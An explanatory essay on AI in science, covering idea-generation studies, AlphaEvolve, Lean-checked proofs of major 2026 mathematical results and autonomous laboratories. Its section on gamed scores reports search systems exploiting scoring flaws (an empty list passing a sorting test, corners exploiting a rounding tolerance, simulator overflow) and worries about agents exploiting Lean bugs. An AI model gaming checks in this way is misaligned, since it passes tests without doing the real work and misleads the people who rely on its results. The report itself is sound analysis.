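The dispute is over how much of the answer was already in print. Penadés said, "Everything was already published, but in different bits." Co-Scientist had a 2023 paper from the same laboratory on how these elements take virus tails. The team then thought an element could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, but later discovered that it could also use tails floating outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer partly because it did not account for the supposed limit that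 had hindered the team.

That makes the case weaker evidence of originality but quite strong evidence of recombination. The people who wrote some of the published pieces had access to the others, yet did not put them together for years. But Penadés had already decided that the question was how these elements spread. The system was given that question and a paper about stolen tails, so it had far fewer possibilities to consider than the laboratory had at the start.

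### Telling good ideas from bad ones

Two linked experiments support the finding that language models' ideas lose their advantage in novelty once experts carry them out. For the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in language processing to write ideas on set topics. Other experts reviewed these and a model's ideas without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the humans' 4.84.

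In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each received one of the ideas at random, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Scores for the model's ideas then fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and excitement. The result is convincing because random assignment kept the model's ideas from going systematically to worse researchers. However, the ideas came from a 2024 model, and models have improved a great deal since then.

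More recent results suggest that judgement is improving less reliably. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models; two scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, random guessing would score 60% or higher about one time in 25, so the differences between models may mean little, but the gap between models and people is less likely to be due to chance.

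That gap would matter greatly in a large search. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and the experts' labels are correct. When choosing from 10,000 ideas, a judge who ranks about 60% of random pairs correctly would pick one about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, while a judge who ranks about 77% correctly would pick one about 2.9 above it. Kirgis and colleagues also saw poor judgement in their agents, which suggests the same weakness.

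Making a model more cautious doesn't necessarily help. According to Google DeepMind, agents tuned for caution drift towards what scientists already know, while agents tuned for originality make more errors. AlphaFold partly avoids this problem by giving a confidence score for each part of a prediction. Nobody has worked out how to do the same for open-ended hypotheses, and the backlog of untested ideas is growing.

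### Posing the problem

In each of these examples, someone supplied the goal. In Battleday and Gershman's terms, Co-Scientist works on the easy problem of science, even when the biology is difficult. Their hard problem is to specify which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it must satisfy. There is nothing to optimise until that is done. Scientists rarely manage it in one pass, because they often discover while attempting a solution that they have posed the wrong problem.

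As James Clerk Maxwell developed his theory of electromagnetism, each change to his model altered what it was supposed to explain. He began with a narrow domain, Michael Faraday's observations of magnets and wires, and modelled magnetism as vortices spinning in an invisible medium. Neighbouring vortices would rub against each other, so he added small particles between them, like the idle wheels between gears. The particles turned out to be a good way to represent electric current, which let him extend the model to currents, then static electricity, and eventually light.

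AI Feynman, a newer program in the tradition of BACON, starts much later in the process. It can recover Newton's law of gravity from a table of measurements. But Battleday and Gershman point out that the table already includes the gravitational constant, an idea Newton had to come up with.

They wrote that existing AI could not pose even modest problems, which now looks too strong a claim. Agrawal and colleagues describe an experiment by the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who first found that defendants' faces help to predict whether American judges will jail them before trial. Nobody knew which features mattered, so the economists used an algorithm to alter mug shots in ways that made release more likely, then asked people to describe what had changed. The altered faces looked better groomed, as one might expect, and also fuller. People looking through ordinary mug shots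 would probably never have noticed the link between fuller faces and release, which raises a new question about how judges decide.

Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan also built a procedure that looks for cases where an established theory fails. They tried it on expected utility theory, a standard account of how people choose between gambles. A neural network learns from real or simulated choices, and the procedure searches for gambles where the network's predictions conflict with the theory. Each conflict is an anomaly that a researcher might try to explain.

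These methods solve part of the hard problem by finding phenomena that need explaining. People still supplied the mug shots and the theory, named the difference between the faces, and had to decide which anomalies were worth pursuing. Neither method revises its own domain as Maxwell did, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested didn't either.

Many people who build these systems expect scientists to keep choosing the questions. Kohli describes researchers turning from puzzle solvers into "architects of profound questions", and Alex Davies, who helps lead Google DeepMind's work on mathematics, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide what to pursue next. This is a forecast, and the evidence doesn't show that a machine could never choose well. The practical obstacle is slow feedback, which is even slower for questions than for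 answers because it can take a decade of other people's work to show that a question was worth asking.

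## Searching for answers that a computer can check

A computer can test some kinds of answer in seconds, though it may take a decade to learn whether a question was worth asking. For example, anyone can run a new sorting program on a million numbers and see whether it is faster than the old one. A problem is checkable if a computer can test proposed answers quickly, cheaply and reliably. AI systems work on such problems in a loop. A model proposes an answer, a program scores it or accepts or rejects it, and the result guides the next proposals. Some systems also train the model on these results, so that it makes better first guesses on the next problem.

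### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies this loop to computer programs. DeepMind's white paper describes a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. A person writes a simple first solution, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any solution.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its collection of past programs and puts it into a prompt, along with its score and a few other good programs for inspiration.
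3. Google's Gemini model proposes an edit, naming the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
4. The scoring program runs the new version, starting with easy tests so that hopeless versions cost little.
5. The new version joins the collection with its score, and the cycle repeats.

The collection keeps some lower-scoring programs that work differently from the highest-scoring ones. Without them, the search would soon make only tiny changes to a single design. Gemini learns nothing during a run, so all the progress is in the collection.

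AlphaEvolve found a new method for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly in graphics and AI. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the schoolbook method and 49 by a shortcut that Volker Strassen found in 1969. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Anyone can confirm it by multiplying out the formulas. DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

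### Proof search with Lean

Scores are useful when some answers are better than others, but a proof is either valid or not. Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, which can take months. Lean is a programming language in which they can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says Lean's main attraction is Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, any of which a new proof can use.

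Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. It might begin by writing a as 2m and b as 2n. The remaining goal is to find a whole number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. If the model proposes k = mn, the algebra fails and Lean returns an error, so the model has to try something else. If it proposes k = m + n, the algebra works and no goals remain. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof.

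A harder proof may need hundreds of steps, with many options at each one, so a system needs a way to judge which are promising. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to do this through practice. A language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Even mistranslated problems were usable exercises, and each proof AlphaProof found became training data. When a problem was too hard, it generated variants and trained on those first. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard, after people had translated the problems by hand. *Nature* published the work in November 2025, according to the timeline of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

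The systems behind the results of 2026 often write a proof in ordinary mathematical prose first and translate it into Lean afterwards. For example, OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, and the Lean version followed a day later. In such cases Lean may have done little to guide the search. Outsiders can't easily tell, because AI companies publish few details of how their models reached a proof.

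### The results of 2026

The table lists some of the main results, with the date of announcement.

| Date | Result | System | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart | OpenAI model | Outside mathematicians |
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, with an outside force, can give infinite speeds | OpenAI model | Lean |
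| 6 October | 372 results on open problems, including a faster Fourier transform | OpenAI model | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| 26 October | Proof of the local smoothing conjecture; disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI model | Lean |
| 26 October | Pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions | OpenAI model | Lean and a committee of physicists |
| Early November | Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model | Lean and human experts |
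| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude | Lean, with several independent checkers |
| 24 November | The exact number of steps a Fourier transform needs, in a standard model | OpenAI model | Lean |

The unit-distance problem had been open for almost 80 years when OpenAI (2026) announced its result. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved six months later.

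Local smoothing is roughly the claim that waves can't stay extremely focused, so at a typical moment they are focused much less sharply than at the worst one. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The same announcement covered the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. Hundreds of papers had relied on it to argue that other problems were hard too, so researchers now have to reconsider how fast those problems could be solved.

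A Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and the standard method takes about n log n steps for n measurements. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI's October algorithm takes very slightly fewer. The November result lowers the number to about n√(log n) steps and includes a proof that no method of the same general kind can do better. For about a million measurements, log n is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the number of steps would fall by a factor of four or five if the constant factors that these formulas leave out were equal. Those factors may differ enough to cancel the gain on a real computer.

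The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question by reading exponentially less of the data than a classical computer would need to. Aaronson says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The negative even numbers are zeros, and the hypothesis is that all the others lie on the line where the real part of the input is 1/2.

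An earlier, unsuccessful attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis shows roughly how such a search runs. According to Anthropic, a research version of Claude raised the share of zeros proved to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself check its approaches, while the people in charge did little more than encourage it. The mathematician James Maynard said he saw no way to get from those approaches to a proof of the full hypothesis.

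Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, played a larger part in the successful attempt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account. He began with an easier setting, then steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude contributed a key suggestion near the end. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper.

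The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within about a day:

- They used the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

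The Mathlib statement matters because it was written before this proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it. The checks were also fast. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) records that one checker finished in 28 minutes and another in a little over three minutes, on computers running dozens of processes at once.

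### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Doing so is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The other half is to prove that the theory has a minimum particle mass.

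OpenAI's model produced a construction of quantum Yang–Mills theory and a Lean proof, which OpenAI asked five physicists and mathematicians to review. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the construction was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the construction builds on.

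### Why these fields moved first

Mathematics and algorithm design need no materials or instruments. A failed attempt uses only computing time, and a thousand attempts can run at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each of the 372 October results cost between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the whole search would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million even if every attempt cost as much as a successful one. The model made progress on only about 9% of the problems, but a low success rate is acceptable when failures do no harm.

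Some problems cost far more. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes and said the work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

AI has made mathematical proofs easier to check, as well as supplying more of them. Proof checkers have existed for decades, but people had to translate proofs into code by hand. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on how tightly spheres can pack, says it took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. AI-written code is often wordier than necessary, but the drop in labour is still very large.

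Checkable problems also provide plenty of training data. A model can attempt millions of proofs, and a computer can reliably check each one. Because these checks don't depend on what people already know, the model can keep learning after it has surpassed the people whose work it learned from.

### Gamed scores and faulty simulators

A search finds whatever scores well, including answers that exploit mistakes in the scoring program. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collect examples from older evolutionary programs. One program had to repair faulty sorting code, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. It made the code return an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers out of order.

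Terence Tao and colleagues met the same problem in 2025 when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One task was to find a polygon in which each corner is equally far from four others. The scoring program accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny rounding error, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place. Exact arithmetic prevents this trick, but people have to spend time finding and closing such loopholes.

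Lean is much harder to fool, though it has had bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, says that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. His remedy is a checker that has itself been formally proved correct, which leaves much less to trust.

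Simulators add another source of error, because an answer that works in the simulator can fail in the real world. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1990s attempt to design a system for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. If the braking force was large enough, the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded the force as zero. The search found designs that caused this overflow and earned perfect scores, though they would have wrecked real aircraft. A simulator proved more reliable when Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how it assigns jobs to computers in its data centres. The new rule worked in the real data centres too, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google could test the rule on recent workloads before adopting it, and running jobs generate plenty of data.

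Proofs about physical equations have a similar limit. As Scientific American explains, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations sometimes give a fluid infinite speed, which is impossible in nature. Lean, a program that checks proofs, can confirm that this follows from the equations, but an engineer can't use it to find out when the equations stop describing water.

### The right theorem

A valid proof may also prove the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the number type ℕ, which includes zero. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

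An expert would catch that at a glance, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom, an AI company, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and according to Xena, nobody was known to have checked them all carefully.

Sometimes the formal proof covers less than the accompanying paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere is the same as that sphere for the purposes of calculus. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré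 claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers go further and claim that there are infinitely many exceptions.

### Proofs that nobody yet understands

A checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians also read proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at one page a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 17 months.

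Other proofs are easier to follow. OpenAI's model solved a problem about quantum games that Henry Yuen had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says the proof starts from his paper and overcomes its limits with techniques that specialists in other areas probably knew. He still expected to need time to digest the proof, and he found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning opaque. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts have yet to turn into understanding.

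How much it matters that people understand a proof depends on what the theorem is for. Another program can use a theorem in Lean even if nobody understands the proof, and a faster algorithm saves time even if nobody knows why it works. But people choose new questions partly by seeing why old answers work. If machines produce proofs faster than people can understand them, mathematicians will have to let machines choose more of the questions or accept that research can advance only as fast as people understand the proofs.

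### What this predicts for other fields

The results of 2026 show that language models can do more than repeat what people have written. Quanta Magazine describes one case in which AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had asserted could not exist. How hard a problem was for people also did not reliably predict whether AI could solve it. Williams notes that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%.

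It is less clear whether the ability carries over to other fields. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. There is some evidence that models can judge their own reasoning without a proof checker. More than half of the October results lacked a complete Lean proof, yet by mid-November OpenAI had withdrawn only three papers. More errors may surface, because most of the papers have had few close readers. But if models can tell sound arguments from unsound ones this well, the skill should help in any field that depends on long chains of reasoning.

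In most sciences, however, good reasoning can't settle whether a claim is true, because the answer depends on facts that nobody has measured. Suppose a model proposed 4,000 explanations in biology and 372 were right, the same proportion as in OpenAI's search. A reviewer who judged each one correctly 80% of the time would accept about 298 right explanations and 726 wrong ones, so fewer than a third of those accepted would be true. Mathematicians can discard the failures with almost no effort, but biologists would have to run laboratory experiments to identify them.

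Success in mathematics is therefore a better guide to fields where someone can build a trustworthy check, such as parts of software and chip design, than to other fields. Building the check can itself be a large research project, like the decades of experiments behind AlphaFold.

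## Experiments run by machines

In most sciences, checking an answer means making or growing something and measuring it. In automated laboratories, software and robots do this in a loop much like AlphaEvolve's. But each pass takes hours and uses up materials, so choosing the next experiment well matters much more.

### From prediction to result and back

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the furnace temperature that gives the highest yield of a ceramic powder. It has tried 700 °C, which gave 40%, and 800 °C, which gave 60%.

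The software first needs a model that uses those results to predict yields at other temperatures. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields. For each untried temperature, it produces a predicted yield and a standard deviation, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near tested temperatures and grows with distance from them.

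The software then needs a rule for picking the next test. Bayesian optimisation combines a model like this with a rule that balances high predictions with high uncertainty. One such rule, the upper confidence bound, adds the standard deviation to the prediction and picks the test with the highest total. The balance matters because software that always picked the highest prediction might never look far from its first good result, while always picking the greatest uncertainty would use many tests on poor prospects.

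The table applies this rule to the ceramic powder. The model starts with an assumed average yield of 50%, a standard deviation of 20 points, and a correlation of about 0.6 between yields at temperatures 100 degrees apart.

| Temperature | Predicted yield (%) | Score | Prediction after testing 900 °C (%) | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 °C | 50 ± 3 | 53 | 51 ± 3 | 54 |
| 850 °C | 64 ± 8 | 72 | 60 ± 3 | 63 |
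| 900 °C | 62 ± 15 | 77 | Measured: 54 | – |
| 1,000 °C | 53 ± 20 | 73 | 46 ± 14 | 60 |

The highest predicted yield is at 850 °C, but the rule picks 900 °C, where the yield could turn out much higher. The test gives a yield of only 54%. Updating the predictions with this result lowers them on both sides of 900 °C and makes them more certain, so the rule picks 850 °C next. People decide how much weight the rule gives uncertainty, and doubling that weight would have made 1,000 °C the first test.

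The rule for choosing experiments depends on the laboratory's goal. To decide between two explanations, for example, a laboratory should run the test for which their predictions differ most, even if that test gives a poor yield.

After the model picks a temperature, such as 900 °C, and before it learns from the result, software has to turn that choice into a protocol that specifies the weight of each powder, the crucible and the heating rate. Robots run the protocol and an instrument measures the product. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that the conditions the software orders, the conditions the sample experiences and the conditions the instrument records can all differ. If a robot spilled some of the powder, a 54% yield at 900 °C is misleading, and the model will steer later tests away from a good temperature. The yield alone can't show whether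 a poor result came from the software's choice of experiment or from a robot's error in running it.

### Cheaper proteins from GPT-5 and Ginkgo

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in an extract of broken-up bacteria instead of in living cells. The mixture has dozens of possible ingredients, which allow far too many recipes to try. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to look for a cheaper recipe. Their test protein glows green, so the brightness of a sample shows how much protein it contains.

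GPT-5 replaced the statistical model and the selection rule. It designed whole plates of 384 small wells, usually with four copies of each of 78 recipes, and a checking program rejected designs the robots couldn't run. The robots mixed the ingredients, left them to react for about 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested nearly 30,000 recipes on 480 plates.

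The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published method. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues took the published method's figures from its publication, so the two weren't tested side by side.

GPT-5 deserves credit for only part of the saving. The paper's figures imply that the cost of a litre of mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,280. More than 80% of that drop came from using less bacterial extract and DNA, and the protocol fixed the amounts of both. GPT-5 contributed partly by finding recipes that gave a high yield despite the smaller amounts, but staff also improved the extract and the DNA halfway through. At the same point, they gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the rival method. Performance jumped in the next round, and nobody can say how much each change contributed.

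The robots' measurement also didn't perfectly predict the final result. Reactions in small wells get less oxygen than reactions in tubes, which staff tested by hand. Of the six top recipes in the paper, the cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the 384-well plates. The recipes also didn't all work for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one recipe on twelve other proteins, a standard test could detect only six of them.

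GPT-5 rarely made serious mistakes in the designs that reached the robots. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental flaws. On one of those plates, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in each well. Choosing among valid designs was harder. In the early rounds, another language model scored them in the role of a senior scientist, but the top recipes came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike.

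### Yeast experiments at Chalmers

King's group built Eve, the successor to Adam, to look for drugs. A newer system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden uses Eve to study yeast, and Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, give an unusually full account of how it works:

1. One program searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, such as a group of mutant strains that lithium harms more than usual.
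2. Another looks for links between those patterns and the levels of amino acids in the cells. The lithium-sensitive strains tended to have less arginine, which suggests that extra arginine might protect yeast from lithium.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4o model drafts several experiments to test the hypothesis, picks the best and converts it into instructions for the robots.
4. The robots grow yeast for 20 hours with and without the extra nutrient, and include a different amino acid as a control.
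5. Instruments record the growth and measure whether the nutrient built up inside the cells.

The first two steps produced 1,933 hypotheses, and the researchers evaluated nine. Growth changed in the predicted direction for three of them. The hypotheses also required the nutrient to build up inside the cells, which clearly happened for only one of the three, the prediction that extra arginine makes caffeine more harmful to yeast. Arginine did little for yeast in lithium. The system predicted that lysine would make yeast more vulnerable to concentrated sugar, but lysine protected it.

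The system also used its data to choose another experiment. After a failed prediction about formic acid, software looked for substances linked to better yeast growth in the acid. It picked aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock, and a new experiment found that it partly protected the yeast. Formic acid and aminoadipate are each highly toxic alone, so some of the apparent protection may only mean that growth was already too low to fall much further when they were combined.

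These findings are small and the success rate is modest, but the system proposed biological links that nobody had reported and then tested them, which is more than adjusting a recipe. It also stored the results of every experiment, including the controls, so it could check the ninth hypothesis without a new experiment.

### The A-Lab and its "new" materials

The A-Lab in Berkeley works with solid powders, whose products are harder to identify. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. The team took its targets from a public database of predicted materials and cross-checked them against predictions from Google DeepMind, the developer of GNoME.

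The A-Lab identifies a powder by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software finds an arrangement that fits the pattern. Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University reanalysed the data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials.

Their main objection was that the predictions overlooked disorder. A prediction might describe a crystal in which iron and cobalt atoms each have their own positions. In a furnace, the two metals often mix at random across those positions, which makes a different material. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that two-thirds of the predictions were ordered versions of compounds chemists already knew in disordered form. He also called the software's analysis of the diffraction patterns "very beginner" and said it had misidentified some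 of the products.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, but the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In January 2026 the team published a correction acknowledging that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). By "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. After a manual reanalysis, they confirmed 36 of 40 successes, called four inconclusive and removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

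The corrected count of 36 out of 57 includes partly disordered versions of the targets. If those count as successes, the result is decent evidence that robots can make many of the compounds on a list. It is very weak evidence of discovery, because the team no longer claims that the materials were new to science.

The problem extends beyond one laboratory. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. Ten came out disordered and eleven separated into other materials. Only three were clearly new compounds with a predicted, ordered structure. The team used only one method, melting the ingredients together with an electric arc, so some of the others might form by a different method.

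Success also varies with the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a well-understood family, and another that made none of 15 in less familiar systems. No single success rate applies to all of GNoME's 380,000 candidates. But GNoME's predictions also describe ordered crystals, so many of them are likely to have the same problem.

### What the robots can't do alone

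Even the most automated of these laboratories depends on people to prepare materials. Ginkgo's staff grew the bacteria, broke them open and purified the extract, then loaded the robots. In the first round, copies of the same recipe often differed in yield by more than 40%. GPT-5 recorded the problem in its laboratory notebook, but staff had to test the liquids by hand, dilute some and replace others before the typical variation fell to 17%.

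Runs also fail partway through. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop the A-Lab at night. The system then alerts a graduate student, who logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. One reason runs fail is that robots in most automated laboratories don't check for errors as they move, according to Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026). R&D World reports that AutoLabs, a language-model system, could fully carry out only two of its five benchmark experiments on a physical robot.

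Failures are more likely where an experiment combines different kinds of equipment. Researchers at the University of Nottingham built a system that mixes liquids, moves them to a furnace and retrieves the finished sample. Attwood (2026) reports in *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* that getting robots to work reliably across such stages is a key challenge. Many instruments are also designed for human operators. The A-Lab team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it, and researchers at Chalmers still carry some plates and files between machines that aren't connected.

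Animal experiments are especially hard to automate. A mouse experiment may take weeks, each mouse is different, and someone has to feed the animals, watch for illness and justify the study to an ethics committee. A robot could give the injections, but that would save only a small part of the time.

Cheaper labour wouldn't make experiments free. Smith and colleagues say that most of the cost of an autonomous laboratory comes from ingredients and disposable supplies rather than staff. Robots that work all night use up these materials faster.

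### Speed, numbers and range

Claims about the speed of automated laboratories often combine how long one experiment takes, how many experiments can run at once, and how many kinds the laboratory can do. Sisson reports that the A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Most of that gain presumably comes from working around the clock and handling many samples together, because the powders can't react 100 times as fast in the furnace.

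Running more experiments at once is a poor substitute for running them faster when each test depends on the result of the last. A chemist who knows that a powder decomposes somewhere within a 1,000-degree range can find the temperature to within one degree in ten tests, by testing the middle of the range and then the middle of each half that remains. If she had to run all the tests at the same time, she would need about 1,000 samples.

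*GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science. The project completed only six rounds in six months. That was enough time for more than 200 consecutive 20-hour reactions, so reaction time wasn't the main limit. Preparing materials, running dozens of plates per round and fixing the process took up much of the remaining time. The pace improved, with the last three rounds taking two months in total. Better organisation could speed up the work further, but it can't shorten the 20-hour reaction.

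The range of possible experiments also limits what an AI can discover. GPT-5 suggested enzymes that might have cut costs, but Ginkgo couldn't buy most of them. Ginkgo's staff also wrote every robot protocol, so GPT-5 could change the recipe but not the type of experiment. With faster robots and more wells, GPT-5 could have searched the same recipes more thoroughly, but it still couldn't have followed up a surprising result with a new kind of measurement, as a scientist with access to another instrument might.

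### Which fields are close

Closed-loop research works best where experiments use small amounts of liquid, standard containers and known ingredients, and where an instrument returns a clear number within about a day. Much of reaction chemistry meets these conditions, as do studies of microbes and protein production. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes a system that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions by itself. Thin films for solar cells are also well suited. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes a laboratory that can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices in a working day.

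In some fields, machines can make observations without manipulating what they observe. An instrument on the Perseverance Mars rover detects interesting spots in a rock as it scans and measures them for longer. Xu and colleagues count this as adaptive measurement, but it doesn't establish what the rock shows about Mars's past.

Research on solid materials is further from a closed loop, because powders are awkward to handle and the A-Lab's software had trouble identifying what it had made. The dispute over the results of the lab's 17 days of experiments took more than two years to lead to a correction.

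Medical research is even further from automation. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A robot can test overnight whether a drug kills cancer cells in a dish, but only a clinical trial can show whether it helps patients.

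## Trials, instruments and materials that take time and money

A clinical trial can't finish before its patients have had time to get better or worse. Much other research also has to wait for something physical. Money, better organisation or cleverer analysis can shorten some of these waits more than others.

Time is hardest to save where a process has to run its course. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that some mouse studies of disease give no useful result until the animals have aged. To test how a battery wears over ten years of daily charging, a laboratory has to run about 3,650 cycles. At eight cycles a day this takes 15 months, but fast charging may cause damage that normal use wouldn't, and some of the slow chemical ageing won't have happened yet.

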